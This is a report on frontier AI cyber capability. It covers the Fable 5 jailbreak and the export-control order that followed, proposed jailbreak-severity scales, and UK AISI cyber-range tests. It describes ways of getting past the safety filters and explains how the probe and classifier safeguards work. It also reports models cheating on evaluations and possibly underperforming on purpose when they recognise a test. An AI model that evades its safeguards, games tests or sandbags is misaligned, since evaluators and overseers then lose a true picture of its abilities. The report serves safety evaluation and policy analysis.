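Independent researchers find many vulnerabilities, often for bug bounties, which are rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic lets them apply for Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however skilled they are, so a bug hunter who needs to build an exploit to prove that a flaw matters may still be blocked. People who work under a pseudonym must also reveal their identity to Anthropic, which some will not want to do.

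OpenAI is more open to individuals than Anthropic, since they can apply for Red as well as Blue. But it gives its newest Cyber models to selected customers first, so independent researchers may have to wait. It is also offering defenders $1 billion in credits towards the cost of using the models, as announced on its *Daybreak* page.

Anthropic says most people do not need special access for everyday secure development, because its public models can review code and patch known flaws. Applicants it turns down can reapply after a week. Anthropic warns that even after approval, the model may refuse, or classifiers may block, work that a member's tier allows.

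### Little evidence of results

The two companies have published much more about their rules than about how well the rules work. OpenAI's completion rates show that Red customers face far fewer refusals. SpecterOps, a security company and customer, says GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. This is encouraging, but it is one customer's account in OpenAI's own announcement.

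OpenAI also reported in April that Codex Security, its product for finding and repairing flaws, had helped fix more than 3,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. That figure covers a separate product, so it does not show what trusted access added. The Firefox and Linux results came from OpenAI's own researchers, so they show what the model can do for experts who did not have to apply for access.

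To judge the checks, an outsider would need to know how many applicants each company rejected, how many approved accounts it later found being misused, and how many approved accounts were stolen. OpenAI's programme announcements from February to August and Anthropic's help pages give none of these numbers. Anthropic's threat report in September found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos models, but it covered a period that ended in August, before individuals could apply for access to them.

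## Claude Fable 5 and the US export-control order

Most of a model's users never apply for verified access. For them, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, released the same day, but with filters meant to block use of its cyber skills. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

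### Two filters and a weaker substitute

Anthropic describes Fable 5's cyber safeguard in the model's system card. All traffic is first screened by a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity while it processes a conversation. If the probe detects something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a classifier, a separate language model trained on examples of harmful cyber requests. The safeguard then uses both results to decide whether to block the request. Running a second language model on every message would be slow and expensive, while the probe adds little computation because it reuses numbers that the main model already computes.

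In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to the latest Opus model (Opus 4.8 in June), and the user sees a notice. Customers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have turned on the same fallback.

When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the filters intervened in 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 is no more useful for cyber tasks than Opus 4.8.

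Several groups tried to get past the filters before the release. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, each with its usual safeguards. A public competition against very similar filters drew about 100,000 attempts, of which two succeeded, both on simpler tasks.

Testers at the UK's AISI got further, and within a few hours had a jailbreak that got the model to answer individual questions about cyber offence. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks.

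Anthropic therefore knew when it released Fable 5 that narrower jailbreaks existed. It expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and planned to fix gaps as people reported them.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the first gap to cause trouble. In the week of the release, they discovered that Fable 5 would identify vulnerabilities in a program if they asked it to review and fix the code, and they told Anthropic.

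The government learned of the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber skills of every frontier model, including Anthropic's competitors' models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

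The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Both sides agree that Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and kept Fable 5 online.

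The letter from the Department of Commerce arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered foreign residents and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had turned both models off for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

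### How much the jailbreak added

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, plays down the finding. It describes the jailbreak as essentially a request to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. It says the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

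Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's evidence in detail. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Unlike the first statement, it also discloses that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model from Anthropic's cheapest line.

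Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, sided with Anthropic after reading Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shared with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what they had found.

Sacks used a different standard. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he argued that the filters separated a consumer product from Mythos's full cyber abilities, and that it was hard to call a bypass anything but serious. By this reasoning, the flaws Amazon happened to find matter less than what someone else might get from Fable 5 with the same request.

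Anthropic's comparison does not fully answer that worry. If weaker models find the same flaws, the demonstration gave an attacker nothing new. But Fable 5's advantage over weaker models is on harder problems, and only testing the technique on those would show whether it works there too. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but *Redeploying Fable 5* does not describe a test on harder problems.

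Anthropic gives a reason to expect that the technique would not reach much further. It sets the filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filters therefore unlocks only requests within this margin, well short of the dangerous ones. Anthropic says Amazon's finding falls within the margin.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the general case for intervention, which is that if people could easily get past the safeguards, Fable 5 might pose the kind of national security risk that prompts governments to act on other technologies. But tests before release suggest that the safeguards were not easy to get past. On the published evidence, Anthropic was right about how much Amazon's demonstration showed, and officials had reason to ask what might be possible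 beyond it.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, read the episode as a dispute about measurement, because the government and Anthropic had no shared method for measuring how much a jailbreak adds to what other public models can do. They also argue that tests often credit a model with work done by its harness.

### Tests and restoration

The government removed the controls in two steps. On 26 June, it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Anthropic's foreign employees got an exemption the same day. On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Center for AI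 Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI, the US government's tester, tried both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

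The verdict is publicly known only through Anthropic, which had a clear interest in repeating it. If Anthropic reported it accurately, it is awkward for the Department of Commerce, because CAISI is part of that department and CAISI's praise covers the safeguards in place when the department issued the order.

An independent test in July supports this. The organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that none of the attacks worked on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for either at $14,000 or more. The other two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, were both jailbroken, and the estimated cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four. A cost of $14,000 would not stop a government or a successful criminal group,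 however. FAR.AI published the results after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so they are little evidence about the version that Amazon tested.

Riegler and colleagues report that the order was lifted with conditions about detecting security risks, collaborating on standards and reporting malicious activity. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It will give the government early access to new models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will also tell the government promptly about significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publication, and provide staff and computing power for government testing.

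In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce. The commitments give officials more chances to object before a release, but do not specify how bad a jailbreak has to be before the government may withdraw a model.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's proposed answer is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, which it drafted with Glasswing partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Anthropic bases the rating on four axes:

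- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

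The total score across the four axes determines a provisional level. Reviewers may raise that level, for example if the developer cannot quickly fix the gap, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

Suppose a restaurant chain's kitchen assistant program must never reveal its recipes, but a customer finds an odd way of asking that gets one out. If the recipe is for plain pancakes, the capability gain is zero because any cookbook has it, so the rating is CJS-0 even if the trick is easy and everybody knows it.

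If the recipe is for a sauce that no competitor has managed to copy, the gain is high. The trick works only for that sauce, so breadth is zero. It works on the first try and the recipe is complete, so ease is high. The customer has told nobody except the chain, so discoverability is zero. If the customer posts the trick online, discoverability rises to the maximum and can raise the overall rating, although the assistant has not changed. If a competitor prints the recipe in a magazine a year later, the gain and the rating both fall to zero.

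Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a real flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it at the time would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Amazon's finding would probably also score zero by this method, provided that Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Conveniently for Anthropic, its scale would have settled the June dispute in its favour. Still, it makes sense to compare a jailbreak with public tools, because blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere does little to stop them and hinders defenders every time.

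A weakness of the comparison is that its standard changes with every release. If public models can all write difficult exploits next year, a jailbreak that unlocks exploit writing will score zero, even though attackers will be more dangerous than they are now. A developer could also lower the score of its own future jailbreaks by releasing a more capable model today. The scale measures what one jailbreak adds, so a government cannot use it to judge whether the overall risk has become too high.

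Who makes the comparison also matters. Riegler and colleagues explain that a jailbreak scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result within a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert help. A developer and a government could easily disagree about each of these conditions.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for handling reported jailbreaks. They would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, and match the response to the severity. In June, testing variants could have shown whether Amazon's request also worked on harder problems.

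CNAS suggests four axes of its own, one of which, depth, has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. Depth distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single answer from one that lasts through a long conversation or a long agentic task. AISI's first successful jailbreak of Fable 5 was shallow, and extending it took days.

### What the filters block, and what it costs defenders

Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

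| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models would miss | block |
| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs and malware | allow, with some blocked by mistake |

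The boundary between the two dual-use categories is hard to apply. A request to check code may turn up an easy flaw or a very difficult one, depending on the code, and often nobody knows which until the search is over. A filter that has to act before then will block some searches that would have found only simple flaws.

The repair in June made this problem worse. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though *Redeploying Fable 5* gives no figure for the increase. CyberScoop expected Fable 5 to become even harder to use for defence. Users had complained before the shutdown that the filters were too broad.

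A false positive affects some defenders more than others. A programmer whose request goes to Opus 4.8 may hardly notice. Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing a flaw that someone has already described, succeeding on 78.1% of the 1,507 such tasks in the CyberGym test, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. It is much worse at finding flaws without hints, so a maintainer who wants to search their own code for unknown problems loses the most. A company that has built Fable 5 into an automated checking tool may get no answer unless it has set up the fallback.

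In July, Anthropic applied looser filters to Opus 5, which was weaker than Fable 5 at building exploits. It expected these filters to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5 users are allowed to search for flaws in source code, which is what programmers write, but not in the compiled programs that companies usually ship.

Whether a user has the source code or only the compiled version is a rough test of who is asking. Developers normally have the source code of their own software, while someone who wants to break into another company's product often has only the compiled version. But the test misclassifies some users. Attackers can read the source code of open-source software, and a hospital that wants to check a supplier's program before installing it may have only the compiled version, in which case the filters block its request.

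Anthropic was stricter with some later models. It widened the safety margin again, at least temporarily, for Opus 5.5, which had caught up with the public Fable 5.1 on most work and with the restricted Mythos 5.1 on cyber tests. Fable 5.2 also kept the strict limits on penetration testing and exploit writing.

Anthropic has thus adjusted its filters to how dangerous each model would be without them. This protects the public, but as a public model gets better at security work, defenders can use less of that skill without applying for verified access.

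### Export control as a tool

Anthropic turned the models off within five hours of receiving the June order. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that Commerce relied on existing export law, which lets it inform a single company that a product now needs a licence. Congress did not have to pass a new law. This speed is valuable if a jailbreak is dangerous, because anyone who learns the technique can use it at once.

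The order was also poorly targeted. Officials were concerned about a gap in Fable 5's filters, but the order also covered Mythos 5, so vetted defenders in the United States and abroad lost a model they used to find flaws. The order distinguished between people by nationality, which is poor evidence of whether someone intends to attack. It applied only to Anthropic, so attackers could still use the other models that had reproduced Amazon's results. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals "don't care whether they're allowed to export something".

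Officials had reasons for the order beyond the jailbreak. One told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass Mythos's level. The official wanted any model at or above that level to go through the administration first, so that the government could strengthen its defences. This helps explain why Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 did not persuade officials, since it covered only one demonstration and they were concerned about everything the model could do without its filters.

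Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic's choice of partners. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. According to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan, one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, according to a source close to the developer. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

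Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak. Anthropic and the government were already in a legal fight over the Pentagon's use of Claude. Some observers suspected that the dispute influenced the decision, but Sacks denied that it had.

The concern about Mythos-level models is serious, but it was a reason to object before the release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of its plan to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and that the government had not objected. After the release, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the model or withdraw it. The source said they gave the company 90 minutes. The fix that eventually satisfied them took about two weeks, so withdrawal was the only way to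 comply in time.

The order's legal basis is also uncertain. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of this kind of export-control power. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The powers it relied on were not designed for AI systems that the public uses online, and courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the United States had not generally counted foreign use of an American online service as an export.

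Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted Congress to set up a transparent process based on technical facts, with rules that apply equally to every frontier developer.

The order gave the government leverage. Anthropic closed the gap that Amazon had found and agreed to closer cooperation within three weeks. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the gap let the model do routine defensive work, and closing it meant blocking more harmless requests. The government also published no criteria for such orders, so other companies had to guess which jailbreak might trigger the next order. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

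### Countries that depend on foreign models

The order at first made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the order to argue that countries without a frontier AI developer, which they call dependent states, have a new security problem. Frontier models are becoming useful for national cyber defence, but the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run them. In June the United States cut off its allies within hours, and customers' contracts usually gave them no remedy.

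Attackers might not lose access at the same time, because they can download open-weight models or deceive a provider, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did with Claude Code. A state that relies on foreign models could therefore lose its best defensive tools while its attackers keep nearly equivalent ones. The supplying government can also restore access selectively and demand concessions, such as limits on cooperation with China. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

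The direct damage to allied defences in June was probably small, since Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Foreign members of Glasswing stood to lose more. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic was still working with it to restore international partners' access to Mythos 5. For a time, anyone in a supported country could use Fable 5 again, while vetted defenders abroad still lacked Mythos 5, the version meant for them.

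Woodward and Rogoyski accept the objection that most successful attacks exploit basic failings, such as old software and weak passwords, which defenders can fix without a frontier model. They say the danger lies mostly in the future and expect it to grow as models improve, and they recommend continued spending on basic security regardless.

Woodward and Rogoyski think almost no country can build its own model, which weakens another objection, that worried countries should do so. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which they treat as the working unit for frontier AI, costs three to five billion dollars and needs about as much power as a small city. They expect single training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Many national programmes also still rely on American chips and partners, so they change the form of the dependence without ending it.

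A country might instead settle for an older model, since the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that much defensive work, such as reading logs and deciding which patches to install first, does not need the best model. But they call the capability an older model provides "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have a better one.

Foreign customers also cannot rely on commercial interest to protect their access. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and would not want to lose it, but the June order showed that a government can override that interest in an afternoon.

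Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access in advance, pool resources with their neighbours and train people who can evaluate and run models. They also want each state to control computers that can run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure, which they estimate would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. These computers would protect a country against a sudden cut-off but would not give it the newest models, and developers may stop publishing open-weight models.

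A guarantee is useful only if the other side believes it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Doing the same with frontier AI would be harder to sustain, because a navigation system stays useful for many years, while a country that trained its own frontier model would soon need a more expensive one.

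## UK AI Security Institute tests of cyber capability

The argument over Fable 5 was hard to settle because nobody had agreed how to measure what a jailbreak adds. Any such measurement starts from what the model can do without safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this since 2023 and publishes many of its results. It has repeatedly had to build harder tests because models mastered the old ones.

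### From single exercises to whole networks

AISI began by asking chatbots questions about hacking, then adopted capture-the-flag exercises, which it sorted into four levels of difficulty. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

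Each exercise tests one skill, but an intruder in a company network has to combine many skills, move between machines and keep track of what has worked. The exercises also represent defensive monitoring poorly, which *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives as one reason for moving on from them. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself.

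AISI's first two cyber ranges were The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The Last Ones has 32 steps, from surveying a company network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI built a vulnerable route through the network for the model to find. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of the model in May.

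AISI has since built harder ranges. Doing Life has basic defences such as real-time antivirus software. Zero Energy, the hardest, follows many standard defensive practices and has no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results of OpenAI's models on it. A week later, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), about an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The Doing Life scores below are from Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*.

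| Range | What it imitates | Complete attacks, with date of publication |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 (April), then 6 of 10 with a later version (May); GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 (May) |
| Cooling Tower | industrial control system | Mythos Preview: none (April), then 3 of 10 with a later version (May) |
| Doing Life | company network with basic defences | Mythos 5: 2 of 10; Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 (December) |
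| Zero Energy | better-defended network of a research company | GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: none; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 (December) |

### How to read three out of ten

The improvement from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten could be partly luck, because the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for three successes and about 26% to 88% for six. GPT-6.2 Astra's result of twelve out of twelve is firmer evidence and implies a true rate above about 73%.

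When complete attacks are rare, the average number of steps completed shows progress more clearly than the number of successes alone. Across its ten attempts at The Last Ones in April, Mythos Preview succeeded three times and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A low success rate can still be dangerous. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of at least one success. But this assumes that failure has no consequences for the attacker. The April ranges had no penalty for setting off security alerts, while on a real network the first failure that triggers an alert might bring in a security team.

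A model that fails a test may still have the capability being tested. Zero successes in ten attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office-network parts of Cooling Tower, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has to check how a model got its result. In July, it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may score well without having the skill being tested. A model could also score below its true ability if it recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. In April, an agent running inside one of AISI's closed test environments identified the institute by name.

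### Zero Energy and the missing defenders

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy cyber range. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped to build it and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer, but OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it.

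GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The median for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, was 42.6 hours and $429. The widely reported figure of five hours and $50 came from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the test, which is a different task from passing it.

AISI was most struck that the two models, with no planted route to find, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before. This behaviour weakens an objection to the earlier results, that a model which completes The Last Ones has only followed a planted route.

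Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) collects the limits of this result that AISI itself points out. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started as intruders who already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A small network gives an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to search.

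Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no team watched for the intruder, cut off its access or changed passwords while it worked. The test therefore can't show whether either model could stay hidden on a defended network or keep its access once someone noticed. This gap matters more than the others because the limited evidence on hiding suggests little progress. When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September, the model scored 52% on tasks about evading detection, compared with 51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was clearly better on most other skills.

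Thesis9 quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". This fairly describes the models' abilities, since more time or better tools could only reveal more. But an attack on a real company might still be less successful than the test.

AISI also says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical, its highest level of cyber risk. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. Irregular concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be right, because the two organisations tested different systems and there is no common standard for when a network counts as hardened. Whoever designs the test therefore decides whether a target is hardened enough for the threshold to apply.

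### How fast capability doubles

AISI tracks progress over time by measuring models' time horizons, which put weak and strong models on the same scale. Each task in a set of isolated security exercises has an estimate of how long a human expert would need, and a model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

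AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date. If H₀ is the time horizon at the start and d is the doubling time in months, the time horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time, d, at 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length first appeared. In a year, a time horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends, and in May AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

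The estimate depends partly on limited data. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI also fitted the curve to few models, although leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software engineering tasks, found a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period. This makes it less likely that AISI's trend results only from its choice of tasks, and is consistent with the view that cyber skill grows with general coding ability.

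These results do not directly measure risk. A longer time horizon means that a model can do longer exercises of this kind, with no defenders present, but it does not show how many more companies an attacker could break into.

### When a test stops telling models apart

A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long an expert would take, at which its success rate falls to 80%. AISI can estimate it only if the model fails often enough on the longest tasks. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI can't tell from this result whether the model would start failing at 15 hours or at 100.

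Researchers call such a test saturated, which can happen well below a score of 100% because some tasks are faulty or impossible. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only an estimated 60 to 70% of the known flaws it asks models to exploit can be fully exploited in the standard setup. A model that scores 65% may therefore have exploited every flaw that can be exploited, and a reader who assumes that it fails a third of the time would underestimate it.

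Saturation matters because developers compare models to decide whether a new one needs stricter safeguards than the last, and governments do so to decide whether their earlier advice still holds. Irregular's isolated tasks would have been of little use for comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, since Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and Sol had already scored 94%. On Irregular's harder test, Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. On Zero Energy, Astra succeeded in every completed run, while Sol succeeded in none.

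Hard tests have the opposite problem, since weaker models all score zero. Mythos 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol look the same on Zero Energy, although they may differ a good deal. AISI needs ranges of different difficulty, and it has to build the next one before models solve the current one. It built Zero Energy in time, but the range was already too easy for the best model when AISI first used it. In the next version, some runs will start outside the network and others from a foothold inside it, so AISI can measure the two stages of an attack separately.

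### The same model with a higher score

A model's measured ability can rise after its release, even if its developer changes nothing. One cause is a larger token budget for each attempt, which lets the model try more ideas and correct more mistakes. AISI caps its time-horizon tasks at 2.5 million tokens, partly so that it can compare new models with old ones. It allows up to 100 million on its cyber ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

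The token cap can determine whether a model passes a test. GPT-5.5 achieved a perfect score on five of the six longest tasks under the 2.5 million token cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. In July, AISI reported that raising such caps also changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. A low cap understates the ability of recent models the most, because they make better use of a large token budget than older models did.

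If a developer judges a model safe because it failed within a certain number of tokens, that judgement applies only to attackers who would spend no more than that. If computation gets cheaper, it will apply to fewer attackers, because the same money will buy more tokens. A typical successful run on Zero Energy costs $168, which would not deter many criminals.

The other cause is a new checkpoint, a version of the model saved at a different point in its training. AISI's April results for Mythos Preview came from an early checkpoint. The later one completed twice as many attacks on The Last Ones and was the first to finish Cooling Tower. Project Glasswing's members had the stronger version from the start, so for some weeks the best-known government result was for a weaker version than the one they were using.

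Scores can also change for reasons that outsiders cannot identify. In July, Opus 5 got further on Doing Life than any previous model but did not finish it, so Mythos 5 had not finished it either. By December, AISI credited Mythos 5 with completing the attack in two of ten attempts. The token budget, the harness or the range itself may have changed in between, so the difference alone does not show that the model improved.

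### Testing with the safeguards off

AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. Customers using the public version would have encountered refusals and filters, so the twelve successes don't show what those customers could do.

Testing a model without safeguards shows how much harm the safeguards have to prevent. If a model declines to attack a cyber range, the tester learns only that the safeguard worked on that request, not what would happen if it failed. Attackers get around safeguards by finding jailbreaks or taking over accounts with fewer restrictions, and developers deliberately give some customers a more permissive model.

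Testing the product as sold measures how well its safeguards prevent misuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A decision about release needs both this result and AISI's, because Astra is the safer product by OpenAI's measure although AISI's tests show it to be the more dangerous model. A weak model may be harmless even with poor safeguards, while the risk from a very strong one depends heavily on the requests it doesn't refuse (8.5% in Astra's case) and on what an attacker can do with the answers.

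The two kinds of test also go out of date differently. A new jailbreak can make a test of safeguards obsolete at once. If a model completes a task with safeguards off, that result stays valid for that model, although a better harness may later show that the model could do more.

For an open-weight model, the distinction nearly disappears because users can remove the safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, so AISI did not have to remove any safeguards to run them.

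### Crediting the model or the harness

AISI runs its time-horizon tasks with a simple harness. This keeps the results comparable but, as AISI acknowledges, understates what the models could do with a better harness. Other testers use elaborate harnesses and report a single score for the whole system, so readers can't tell how much of the score is due to the model.

Riegler and colleagues tried to separate the two. They wrote a small program with nine planted flaws and built a pipeline that combined a 1.2-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a laptop, with conventional bug-finding tools and test inputs they had prepared by hand. The pipeline found all nine flaws. They then removed the prepared parts and let the model work alone. It found none of the flaws by the stricter measure, which required it to crash the program through one of them, and two by a looser measure, which required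 it to point to the right line of code.

The score of nine out of nine is weak evidence of how the pipeline would perform on other software, because the researchers had improved it over several versions against the same nine flaws. An early version reported a perfect score because it was reading the answers from comments in the code. The gap between the pipeline and the bare model is more informative, but it comes from one program of about 550 lines and one very small model, and the researchers did not test whether a larger model would have managed without the pipeline.

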